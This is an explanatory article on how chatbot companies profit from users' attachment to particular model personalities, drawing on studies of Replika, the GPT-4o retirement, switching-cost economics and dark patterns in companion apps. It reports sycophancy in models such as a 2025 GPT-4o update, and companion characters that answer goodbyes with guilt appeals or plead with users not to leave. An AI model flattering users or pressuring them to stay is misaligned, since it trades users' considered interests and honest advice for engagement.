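# How chatbot companies earn money from users' attachment to particular model personalities

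## Personality, attachment and the argument about revenue

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on a large language model, a neural network that learns from a huge body of writing to produce text. People who talk to the same chatbot for months come to know its *model personality*, the stable tone, warmth, habits and values in its replies. Some users form an *attachment*, an emotional bond with one particular chatbot, and they become distressed if they lose it and refuse substitutes. A *companion app*, such as Replika, Character.AI or Nomi, is sold mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. People have also formed companion-like relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, though the companies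 behind them say such use is rare.

Users who are attached to a model's personality are unlikely to leave. But some of what keeps them may be a fault in the model, such as flattery, and a company that corrects the fault might lose income. Whether this income discourages companies from correcting faults is disputed, and the answer depends on several separate claims that people tend to confuse.

### Where a model personality comes from

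The developer first trains the network on a vast amount of text, from which it learns to continue almost any kind of writing in almost any voice. Post-training then narrows the range of voices. Developers give the model examples of the replies they want and apply a *reward signal*, a score that makes some kinds of reply more likely. By choosing the examples and scores, they also choose the model's manner. OpenAI's head of model behavior at the time wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that how "alive" a model feels depends a lot on these choices.

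The large companies do not publish their full methods for training personalities, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents an open one. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. A larger "teacher" model answered a set of prompts while following the statements, and the model in training answered the same prompts without them. Training then pushed the smaller model toward the teacher's answers and away from its own. Finally, the researchers trained the model on 12,000 self-descriptions and conversations with itself that it had produced in character. The resulting characters, which included humorous, loving and sycophantic ones, held up better against prompts meant to break the role than characters created with written instructions alone. The training hardly changed the models' general ability.

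A company can influence a model's personality with a system prompt, a set of written instructions, normally hidden from users, that it places ahead of every conversation. In the experiments of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a system prompt describing the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant lowered its scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, with no further training. The product can also save facts and past chats and feed them back to the model later. This makes *persona persistence* possible, meaning that a chatbot keeps its character, memory and shared history from one conversation to the next.

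A new version can change a model's personality because it usually means new training, and no single part of the model holds the personality for engineers to copy over. A user's saved history may survive while the model's manner changes. Even a modest update can change that manner. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to undo the change because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable", in the company's words as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI had not intended this, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) it concedes that training can inadvertently teach behavior its own rules forbid.

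Developers can avoid some of this change by steering a new model toward the old one's character. When Maiya and colleagues gave three different models the same character training, the average correlation between the models' rankings of traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. But these were small models, compared on a list of about 150 adjectives, and an attached user may well be harder to satisfy.

*Retirement* is the removal of a model version from a product. *Version access* is the ability to keep using a model after a newer one has replaced it as the default. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it took GPT-4o out of its main interface, and users complained. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes some of these users as mourning.

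### Which traits are misaligned

A *misaligned trait* is a stable tendency of a model that conflicts with its developer's stated rules or works against the user's considered interests. Examples of stated rules include OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, and Anthropic's long statement of the character it wants its model Claude to have. The definition also covers users' interests because a company could write lax rules, or none.

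A user's "considered interests" are what the user would want on reflection. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) counts a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person "would endorse on reflection" that reliance. Knox and colleagues describe the same distinction in terms of first-order and second-order wants. In their example, giving a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to quit satisfies the craving at the expense of the wish to quit.

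OpenAI described its models' default style in February 2025 as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", so warmth was part of the design under the company's rules. Warmth also does not require dishonesty, since a model can stay friendly while it corrects a fact or declines a harmful request. Knox and colleagues separate constant friendliness from flattery for this reason. They suspect that unlimited friendliness does some harm of its own by sparing people the friction from which they learn, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test. There is slight evidence that warmth brings a little flattery with it. Maiya and colleagues trained two broadly similar characters, and the candid one, built to tell hard truths, was less sycophantic than the loving one.

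Playful teasing can look worse than warmth because it reads as an insult out of context. The humorous character in the same experiments was allowed to "gently tease" if it stayed respectful. OpenAI's rules go further. The model should avoid abuse by default, but it should generally comply when a user asks it to "roast" them. A user who enjoys banter today will probably not regret it next month. The same jokes would fail the test if the user found them wounding, so teasing becomes misaligned only when a model keeps it up regardless of who is reading.

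Suppose a user plans to put their savings into a café on a street where nobody walks, and the chatbot calls the plan brilliant. This is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Anthropic defines it as telling users what they want to hear "rather than what is true and helpful". The chatbot's praise is neither true nor helpful, and the user would, on reflection, prefer to know the plan's flaw. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already included an instruction not to say yes to everything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the version that replaced it in October 2026 also instructs the model not to tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

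A trait is defined as a stable tendency, so one gushing reply is not enough to establish one. What matters is how often the behavior occurs, which companies can measure. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, using an automatic classifier to check, among other things, whether the model's praise was in proportion to the merit of the ideas. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). A trait can therefore be mild on average but strong in the kinds of conversations where people are likely to grow attached.

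The last case is a chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave. Knox and colleagues cite an analysis which found that popular companion apps commonly answered goodbyes with guilt appeals, hooks about what the user would miss, or language implying that the user needed the chatbot's permission to go. Anthropic's rules exclude this. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to without compulsion. Where a companion app has no such rule, the standard has to be the user's considered interests, and pleading usually goes against those, because a person who is trying to log off has said they want to leave. Role-play can be an exception, since an adult who picks a character like "possessive boyfriend", which Character.AI has offered, has asked for the pleading. A model would be misaligned if it pleaded unasked, or if it continued after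 the user had stopped playing.

### How chatbots earn money

**Subscriptions** are the most obvious source of revenue. The company offers a limited free plan and charges a monthly fee for more use, better models or extra features, possibly including access to particular versions. *Churn* is the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period. *Lifetime value* is the total profit margin a company expects from a customer before they leave. If churn is constant, lifetime value is roughly the monthly margin divided by monthly churn. A subscriber who brings in a margin of $10 a month is worth $100 at 10% churn and $200 at 5%, so halving churn raises lifetime value as much as doubling the margin. Attachment affects churn through the *switching cost*, which is what a customer loses in money, effort or feeling by moving to a rival product.

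**Virtual items** are single purchases inside an app, such as an outfit for the character, a gift or a bundle of extra messages. Video games made the method familiar. A subscription caps what each person pays, but item sales have no set limit, and a few devoted users can bring in a large part of the money. With item sales, attachment affects how much users spend as well as how long they keep spending.

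Advertising lets a company earn money from people who never pay. Income grows with the number of users and the time they spend, since longer conversations leave room for more advertisements. Every reply costs money to compute, so flat-rate subscribers who seldom write are the cheapest to serve, while a business funded by advertising has reason to keep users talking longer, as long as the advertisements bring in more than the replies cost.

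**Sales to businesses** differ because the buyer and the user are often different people. A firm that pays for a coding assistant or a customer service agent will judge it mostly by its work, and has little use for employees' attachment to it. But businesses also buy access to a model to build their own products on it. Askell and colleagues note that such customers can give Claude a persona, within Anthropic's policies, and Knox and colleagues point out that AI companions are often built on large language models. The model's developer can therefore earn money from attachment to a character it did not design.

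### The argument in five premises

The argument that revenue protects misaligned traits runs as follows.

1. *Some users are attached to one personality and reject substitutes.* The number may be small. In a US and UK survey that Axios describes, under 10% of people aged 25 to 34 reported an emotional bond with an AI system, and no age group reported more. A bond with "an AI system" could also be loyalty to a saved history, or plain dislike of change.

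2. *Companies can charge for that attachment.* Attached users must pay more, or stay longer, than they otherwise would. A devoted user on a free plan without advertisements is only a cost.

3. *Some traits that create attachment are misaligned.* If people attach themselves to warmth, humor and a shared past alone, a company can remove the flattery and keep the customer.

4. *Choosing models by retention and revenue therefore favors those traits.* A company often compares two candidate versions by an *A/B test*, a trial that gives them to different users and compares what those users do. If the more flattering version keeps more subscribers and the company goes by that number, flattery wins, and nobody in the building need have wanted it.

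5. *The effect survives the costs on the other side and changes what companies do.* Lawsuits, bad press, regulation and business customers who want accuracy all push toward removal. The premise requires the revenue to outweigh them at least some of the time.

If all five premises hold, companies keep some misaligned traits that they would otherwise remove. But the argument works only if those traits attract the users whose attachment brings in revenue. The first and third premises use the word "some", so both could be true even if the users who love a personality are not drawn to its misaligned traits. For example, the people who pay to keep a model might love its jokes, while its flattery works mainly on casual users who pay nothing.

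The fourth premise also depends on whether the model or the company is pursuing the revenue. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbade the model to adopt "revenue or upsell" as a goal. In one example, a user short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should answer that the free plan may well be enough. A model could follow that rule even if managers chose that version because subscribers stayed with it. OpenAI has since described the rule as a commitment about its own intentions too, to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. If the company follows that commitment when choosing between versions, the fourth premise would not hold, but we can't tell from a published commitment whether it does.

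The main objection is that adults pay for what they value. Sara Megan Kay, who has an AI husband named Jack, told Axios that most people who choose such companions know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." She adds that Jack isn't afraid to tell her no. A reader who replied to *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* made the same complaint to OpenAI, writing that "we're adults with agency". People buy plenty of comforts that a stranger might think bad for them, and a company that removes a beloved trait for its customers' own good substitutes its judgment for theirs. People who raise this objection can accept the first two premises, and even rely on them, but they dispute the third. Under the second half of the definition, a trait that users would endorse on reflection is not misaligned. If most of the attractive traits are of that kind, choosing models by revenue is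 largely a way of finding out what people want.

The usual reply to the argument about revenue is that payment shows someone wanted a thing when they paid, but people also pay for things they are trying to give up, such as cigarettes. Someone then has to decide which wants are the considered ones, and an AI company is an awkward judge of that. In a passage of its current rules quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI faults both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants.

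## Whether users are attached to a specific personality

The argument about revenue assumes that some users are attached to one model personality and refuse substitutes. Complaints about a new model don't prove that such users exist, because people complain for several reasons about changes to almost any product they use daily.

Users can miss an old model without being attached to its personality. The simplest reason is habit. Someone who has opened the same chatbot every evening for a year will find its successor awkward, then get used to it. Reliance on a model for work can last longer. A copywriter who has spent months learning which prompts suit a model loses the benefit of that effort when the model is withdrawn, but would accept any replacement that did the job as well. Other users just prefer the old model's answers and would switch to a rival that gave better ones.

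Attachment differs from all of these because a replacement of equal ability doesn't make up for the loss. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) makes the same distinction and proposes an experiment to test it. Researchers would compare a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant that matched it in ability, speed and access to the user's saved information. They would separately vary whether participants believed they were still dealing with the same companion. They would also include ordinary service faults as a comparison, to show how much of the distress comes from interruption alone.

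### The personality, the memories and the company

A user can also have a real bond with something other than the personality. Suppose a woman has talked for two years with a chatbot character she calls Max. Max is funny and gentle, and it has a record of everything she has told it about her divorce.

If a company erased the memory of a user's chatbot, Max, but kept the model, Max would be as funny and gentle as before but would no longer know her name. Her bond is with Max's personality if she would be content to start again, and with their shared history if she would feel that Max was gone.

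A company could also keep the memories and change the model. The new Max could still refer to the divorce, but its tone would be brisk. OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was similar, since users kept their past chats but the new model had a different manner. If every user accepted the new Max, the company could retire old models freely as long as it carried the history over. The premise that users are attached to a specific personality therefore requires that some of them would refuse the new Max.

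Research on how people judge identity suggests that some users would be attached to a chatbot's specific personality. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) explains that people decide whether someone is still the same person mainly by deep traits such as personality and morality. They treat a change in those traits as more disruptive than a change in memories, even when judging a loved one with a neurodegenerative disease. The research it describes was about humans, so it gives a reason to expect the same of chatbots but doesn't establish it.

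Finally, imagine that a rival sells an exact copy of Max, with the same model and the same memories, at half the price. If the woman switches, she was attached to Max, not to the company, which had kept her only because nobody else could offer Max. If she stays, the reason might be habit, trust in the company, or a belief that the real Max exists only there. In practice, a rival has no copy of a model such as GPT-4o, so it can at most give a different model the same history.

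*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that people try to preserve a companion by giving the chatbot written instructions or by moving the companion to another platform. In China, at least two large chat platforms removed user-made companions on July 15, 2026, the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect. 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), reports that some users tried to load more than a million characters of chat logs into programs on their own computers. Others, including a restaurant owner called Cheng Yu, let their companions go because they believed that even with the data and memories it would not be the same companion. Only users who think like Cheng Yu are attached to a specific personality in the sense that the premise requires.

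Researchers at MIT's Media Lab studied five online communities for *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026). According to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, many users think of the companion as separate from the company and the model that host it. They can then believe the companion still exists but the platform has trapped or altered it, and some keep trying to restore the old personality. A user who thinks this way could resent the company but keep paying it.

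### Replika and the removal of erotic roleplay

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind the app, responded by removing erotic roleplay, which had been part of the paid subscription, for users everywhere without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now answered, "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March Luka let existing users go back to the old version.

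In a 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, De Freitas and three colleagues compared this event with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. They collected 54,861 posts from subreddits (Reddit forums) devoted to Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They sorted the posts by tone and dominant emotion, and looked for explicit expressions of loss and mentions of mental health. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also increased, and users of both products wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of Replika posts and 15% of ChatGPT posts about attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

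The ChatGPT figures are more useful for judging whether users are attached to a specific personality. Replika's subscribers had lost a feature they had paid for, which would annoy even someone with no such attachment, whereas ChatGPT's users had received what OpenAI called its most advanced model. But a negative post about GPT-5 could still be a complaint about bad answers, so the posts about a companion being gone are better evidence of attachment than the overall rise in negative posts.

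The study also has limits that De Freitas acknowledges. The team measured language and did not assess anyone clinically, so "depressed" in a post is not a diagnosis. People choose whether to post on Reddit, and those who do are probably heavier users than most. De Freitas expects them to react more strongly than the average person. De Freitas also can't tell how much of the reaction comes from their circumstances, such as having few friends offline, and how much from the apps' design.

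The percentages are also shares of posts, not of people. In their 2024 paper, De Freitas and colleagues had already analyzed the Replika event using 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. Daily posts rose from 93 to 374 after the removal, so the negative share could climb steeply even if most users posted nothing. The negative share rose by about 11 percentage points in that analysis, compared with 25 in the later one, which suggests that the size of the jump depends a good deal on how researchers select and classify posts.

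The direction of the change is more certain. The share of negative posts barely changed over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by about four points around another Replika update in June 2023. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labeled as sad. Of these, 65 expressed sadness outright, 60 connected it to changes in the writer's Replika, and 40 described losing the Replika altogether. Other users reacted as dissatisfied customers, and the number of posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

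### How losing a companion compares with losing a product

De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that each of seven things had ceased to exist, and to rate how much they would mourn it on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, below a pet (75) but above the users' favorite brand (47), app, car, voice assistant and game character. On a separate scale of disappointment, Replika scored 75, level with the app and the car. Users therefore expected to mourn Replika more than an app but to be no more disappointed by its loss, which is hard to explain if they merely liked the product.

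In another of the team's surveys, 101 people from Replika subreddits reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a family member. Neither this sample nor the one in the mourning survey can represent users in general. The subreddit group was unusual in feeling about as close to human colleagues as to the apps and brands they used, and the researchers recruited the mourning survey's participants through Replika's official channels, with help from the company's chief executive.

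The same paper includes two experiments with a broader group, users of various companion apps. In the first, 320 people, most of whom did not pay for a subscription, imagined an update to their companion. Some read that it had turned cold and lost interest in deep conversation but otherwise thought and acted as before. Their mourning averaged 51 points, compared with 8 for people who read that nothing had changed. Average mourning for the cold companion was lower, at 39, when the company also offered a way to return to the old version. A change in manner was enough to increase mourning, even without a loss of ability.

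In the other experiment, 302 users imagined updates that made the companion more capable. One group read only that its language skills had improved, so it followed emotional context more easily and stayed on topic. These users agreed that it was more capable, but they scored 46 on a scale of feeling that it was no longer the original companion, compared with 18 for people who imagined no change. They expected to mourn only slightly more than that control group, at 21 points compared with 14. Expected mourning reached 40 when the improvement let the companion love hundreds of other users at the same time. So users may notice any change of identity but grieve mainly over changes that damage the relationship. All of these users were predicting their feelings, and people often overestimate how upset they will be.

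### The #Keep4o protest

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users in August 2025, some protested on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made with that hashtag from August 6 to 14. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts (402) expressed relational attachment, for example by describing the model as a friend or mourning it. About 13% (192) described relying on it for work or other tasks.

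Nearly half of the posts about practical reliance (93) also expressed attachment. A person can lose both a work tool and a companion, so it would be a mistake to sort the protesters into two separate groups. Most of the posts (59%) contained none of the ten themes.

Some users came close to answering the thought experiments in their posts. One, with a companion called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", rejecting the new model as a replacement. Another wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", then complained about its manner. Others found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable for professional work, and they might have been happy with a better successor. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss", but Lai's posts include both grief and complaints about capability.

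Lai tested another possible explanation, that users were angry at being given no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to contain demands about users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to contain the language of grief. Being forced to switch seems to have made people indignant, but it doesn't seem to explain their sadness.

Lai found few users who talked about moving their companion to another service. Many believed it could exist only on GPT-4o, and they also relied heavily on ChatGPT for work and study, so protest was their only option. This belief matters more to a company's revenue than how intensely users grieve, because users who think their companion can't move have a strong reason to stay.

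The 381 accounts posted about four times each on average, and the hashtag selects for people who wanted GPT-4o back. Lai adds that people may exaggerate their grief on social media because they are writing for an audience. The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a cross-cultural analysis, found that a high proportion of Japanese posts expressed attachment.

Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to rise steadily on r/ChatGPT, a large subreddit about the chatbot, almost as soon as GPT-4o launched in May 2024, more than a year before OpenAI withdrew it. This is evidence against the suspicion that protesters discovered their attachment only when they needed an argument for keeping the model. Posts about using the chatbot for mental health support also rose, even as the forum in general came to treat ChatGPT as an ordinary consumer product. The timing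 suggests that something about GPT-4o encouraged attachment, but it isn't enough to establish whether the cause was the model's personality, its other features or a change in who was using it.

### How many users are attached

Estimates of the share of users who are attached to a chatbot range from 0.15% to more than a third, largely because researchers count different things. The highest comes from a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, described by Silicon Canals. OpenAI published the lowest, its own estimate for ChatGPT, in October 2025. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of how people use ChatGPT, based on over 1.1 million conversations.

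| What was counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People in four countries with at least one attachment-related behavior, such as using polite language or missing the chatbot | at least a third | Silicon Canals |
| Americans who use chatbots for personal matters, such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection | 27% | Boles |
| People in the four-country survey whose first choice for sharing secrets is a chatbot | 21% | Silicon Canals |
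| People aged 25 to 34 in the US and UK who report an emotional bond with an AI system | under 10% | Axios |
| ChatGPT messages about relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| ChatGPT users in a given week who show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it | 0.15% | OpenAI |

The largest figure includes people who are merely polite to a chatbot, so it isn't a count of attached users. The smallest, OpenAI's 0.15%, probably leaves out some attached users. OpenAI was looking for worrying cases, such as an exclusive bond that crowds out a person's other relationships, so it might have missed a contented user who would grieve for the model. Even so, 0.15% is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

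The typical ChatGPT user is probably not attached. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 active users, 84.4% of whom used AI mostly for productivity, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14. Those who took the longer break became slightly less lonely. Attached users might have refused to join, but the result does not suggest that most people suffer without a chatbot.

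Companion apps surely have a higher proportion of attached users, but how many users they have is uncertain. Replika claims more than 42 million users, according to Singapore Management University, while De Freitas and colleagues put its active users at 2.5 million in 2024. These figures don't measure how many people would reject a substitute.

### The dispute over the word "attachment"

Some psychologists doubt that these bonds are attachment. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to an attachment figure, turn to it for comfort in distress, suffer when separated from it, and draw enough security from it to explore the world. In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors applied these criteria to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached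 to AI* that they concluded the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

The reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with chatbots, but object that researchers use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences, and group animal-like care robots with apps built on language models. Other reviews support the complaint about terms. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers eight studies of emotional dependence on AI, but only three measured it as an emotional relationship. The other five used measures of addiction. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some dependence scales may mix emotional and practical dependence. A copywriter who panics when a chatbot goes down before a deadline could score high on such a scale without caring about the chatbot's personality.

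The review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* is modest evidence. The researchers did not attempt an exhaustive survey, and they had to reconstruct the set of studies because they had lost the records of their original search. Two of the studies had not been peer reviewed. The review covers work up to 2025, so it does not include the later *Nature Human Behaviour* paper. It found that 12 studies do not establish attachment, but better studies might.

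De Freitas disagrees, arguing in an account published by Harvard that companion users show evidence of all four functions. As evidence of closeness, he cites a study of 14 Replika users who made the app part of their bedtime or lunch routine. The sample is small, and the routine could also be a habit. Lakhan sees only tentative evidence that a chatbot gives people the security to explore the world.

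Better measures are starting to appear. Lakhan describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, tested on 1,259 people, and a separate dependency scale, tested on 1,333. The attachment scale distinguishes emotional closeness from the use of AI in place of human contact. Loneliness was associated with this substitution but not with attachment overall, so the common view that attached users are lonely may be partly wrong.

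The dispute matters a great deal to clinicians but less to the argument about revenue, which requires only that users are distressed by the loss of a model and refuse substitutes. Only the distress has solid evidence. The evidence for refusal comes from a few posts and interviews and from responses to imagined updates. It shows that some users feel this way, but not how many would keep refusing substitutes if the old model were gone for good.

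## How companies charge for attachment

A company earns more from users who would be distressed to lose its chatbot only if that distress leads them to pay more or stay longer. Economists have long studied how companies profit from customers who find it hard to leave, mostly in markets such as bank accounts, printers and razors.

### Switching costs and hold-up

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces switching costs to investments specific to one seller that the customer would have to repeat with another. Someone who changes banks must close one account and open another, and someone who changes software must learn a new program. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) adds that switching costs can be psychological. A user attached to a chatbot faces both kinds, because a new chatbot would have no record of their past conversations and they would also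 lose the bond.

Loyalty can have a measurable monetary value even for a trivial product. Farrell and Klemperer cite an analysis of breakfast cereal purchases in which households behaved as if switching cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any of the brands. Cereal requires no setup or learning, so the barrier was presumably habit or liking. The estimate is rough because it is based on the assumption that shoppers think only about today's purchase.

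Switching costs lead to what economists call the *hold-up* problem. Once one side has made an investment that is worth little elsewhere, the other side can demand better terms. A contract that fixed all future prices would prevent this, but most contracts cover only the present. Companion apps' terms guarantee even less. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of five popular apps and found that four (Nomi, HiWaifu, Paradot and Linky) let the company change the terms immediately and without notice.

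Hold-up does not always leave the customer worse off. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical companies compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit to its later price. Suppose, with invented figures, that serving the customer costs $60 a year and switching costs the customer the equivalent of $40. In the second year the current company can charge just under $100, because a rival can't profitably charge less than $60 and the customer would still lose $40 by switching. Both companies foresee this profit, so they compete for it by cutting their first-year price to $20. The customer pays $120 over the two years, which equals the cost of the service. In general, if service costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ in the two periods and switching costs *s*, the prices are *c*₁ − *s* and *c*₂ + *s*, and *s* drops out of the total. This holds even if the customer doesn't foresee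 the second price, as long as the companies do.

Many companion apps resemble this model in that people can start for free, but the people who get the bargain are often not the ones who pay the high price. Most people who try an app will never grow attached to it and will leave after the free period, while the attached users who stay pay for everyone. Farrell and Klemperer acknowledge this kind of unfairness in markets where the early buyers and the locked-in buyers are different people. They also judge that switching costs are, on balance, more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Klemperer concedes that real markets provide little convincing evidence about the effect on profits, although a few laboratory experiments suggest that profits rise.

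### What a loyal subscriber is worth

A company that could see how attached each user was could charge each one a different price. But a subscription normally has one price for old and new customers, and Farrell and Klemperer describe such a price as a compromise between charging locked-in customers more and attracting new ones. With a single price, companies earn money from attachment mainly because attached users are less likely to cancel.

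Lifetime value is the sum of the expected margin for each month. With a monthly margin of *m* and monthly churn of *c*, the company earns *m* in the first month, *m*(1 − *c*) on average in the second, *m*(1 − *c*)² in the third, and so on. The series adds up to *m*/*c*.

A hypothetical company earns a margin of $15 a month per subscriber. A subscriber's lifetime value is $300 if 5% of subscribers cancel each month and $750 if 2% do. The company therefore earns two and a half times as much from loyal subscribers without charging them a higher price.

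Suppose 100,000 of this company's subscribers are attached to one version of its model, and 30% of them would cancel if they lost it. Retiring the version would cost the company $450,000 of margin a month (30,000 subscribers at $15 each). Keeping it is profitable if the extra cost of serving it is less than $450,000 a month, or $4.50 for each attached subscriber.

The result depends heavily on how many people who threaten to leave actually do. If only 5% canceled, the company would lose $75,000 a month and might do better to retire the version and accept the complaints. The loss also shrinks over time, because some of the 30,000 would have left anyway. At 2% monthly churn, the monthly loss would fall from $450,000 to about $353,000 after a year.

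The company could also move the old version to a more expensive plan. If that raised the margin to $20 and 10% of the attached subscribers left over the price, the group would bring in $1.8 million a month, before the extra cost of running the old version. The group would bring in $1.5 million if the company kept the old version at its current price, and $1.05 million if the company retired it. In this example, the company earns more by charging for the attachment than by keeping the price the same, provided that few subscribers refuse to pay.

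A company that found lower churn among its attached users couldn't be sure that attachment was the cause, because someone who finds a chatbot useful every day is likely both to grow fond of it and to keep paying. Comparing cancellations after a change to the personality alone would give clearer evidence, and a company would have to run that test on its own customers.

### Subscription tiers

A company can offer several plans instead of charging everyone the same price. The free or cheap plan keeps casual users, and the expensive ones include the features that attached users want most. Some apps advertise closeness as the upgrade. Ruchica S's *Always There. Yours for a Subscription* quotes Replika's documentation, which offers buyers of its Ultra plan "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection". Replika also charges for voice messages, background calls and a relationship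 status. According to Rauh and colleagues, Paradot describes its subscribers' companion as "smarter, more emotionally aware".

Rauh and colleagues, mostly at Trinity College Dublin, audited how five apps present such offers. From a list of more than 130 products, they picked the most-used ones that explicitly simulate relationships and let people customize the character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher worked through each app with a fixed script and recorded the screen, first creating an account and a character, then trying everything available for free, and finally buying in-app currency and a subscription, using the paid features and canceling. Two team members independently annotated the recordings of the free and paid stages for each app, then met to compare notes.

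They looked mainly for *dark patterns*, interfaces that manipulate information or steer choices in ways that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended it. They counted 87 cases in which information was unclear, missing, late, false or misleading, and 100 in which the app skewed or restricted the user's choices. They put another 89 in a catch-all category, including ads that appeared just when the user was likely to want the next screen. Three of the apps award levels for the user's relationship with a character.

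| App | Problems with information | Skewed or restricted choices | Relationship levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | yes |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | no |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | no |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | yes |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | yes |

These counts are a poor measure of how far the apps exploit attachment. More than half of the skewed choices were cases of lopsided presentation, and about two thirds of those involved buttons, such as a large one for subscribing next to a small X for declining. Such buttons work on inattentive people whether or not they care about the character, and online shops use them too. Annotators can also find more faults in an app simply because it has more screens. They disagreed most often about the catch-all cases (11 of the 89), partly because they couldn't settle when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation.

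Other designs in the audit do depend on the relationship. Replika shows the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, so the user sees the character while deciding whether to pay. The avatar also acts pleased when the user buys it something. In Linky, Paradot and Replika, certain actions raise the relationship level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". When the tester said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the characters expressed sadness or asked why.

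The design of these payment screens strongly suggests that companies expect attachment to sell, but the audit can't establish that it does. The sessions were short and simulated the experience of a new user, who has had no time to become attached, and the researchers did not measure spending. They also searched a year of Google Play reviews and found complaints about prices and about features that didn't appear after payment, but these came from unhappy customers, some of whom had probably already left.

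Developers of small companion sites are more open about their methods. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) includes interviews with four of them. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI alone from a flat in Paris, said "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible". The site allows 10 free messages a day and sells subscriptions at $12.49 and $24.99 a month. A visitor can design a character's looks for free but has to pay on clicking "create". If a user stops writing for several days, the site sends an automated email that refers to their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

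Campo's figures suggest that these methods had not yet earned much from attachment. Seewa had nearly 400 users, about 5,000 messages and roughly $100 a month in revenue, which at its prices means between four and eight subscribers. The average user had exchanged about 13 messages, hardly enough to form a bond, even if Campo is right that some users get attached. The demand for payment at "create" is a small hold-up, since the visitor stands to lose only a few minutes of design work.

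HereHaven, another small site, doesn't limit free messages. Its developer, Dennis Colley, charges for longer replies, more personas and several chats at once with the same character. Free users can take as long as they like to grow attached before they have a reason to pay, which is closer to the economists' model of a bargain followed by a higher price.

A company can charge for attachment without measuring it, because use is so uneven. On OpenCharacter, a platform that Minh Luong built and later sold, the average user spent about 30 minutes a day and the top 1% spent three to four hours. A company that charges for more messages will charge these heavy users more, including those who are writing a long story and feel no particular attachment to the characters.

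### Grok's companions

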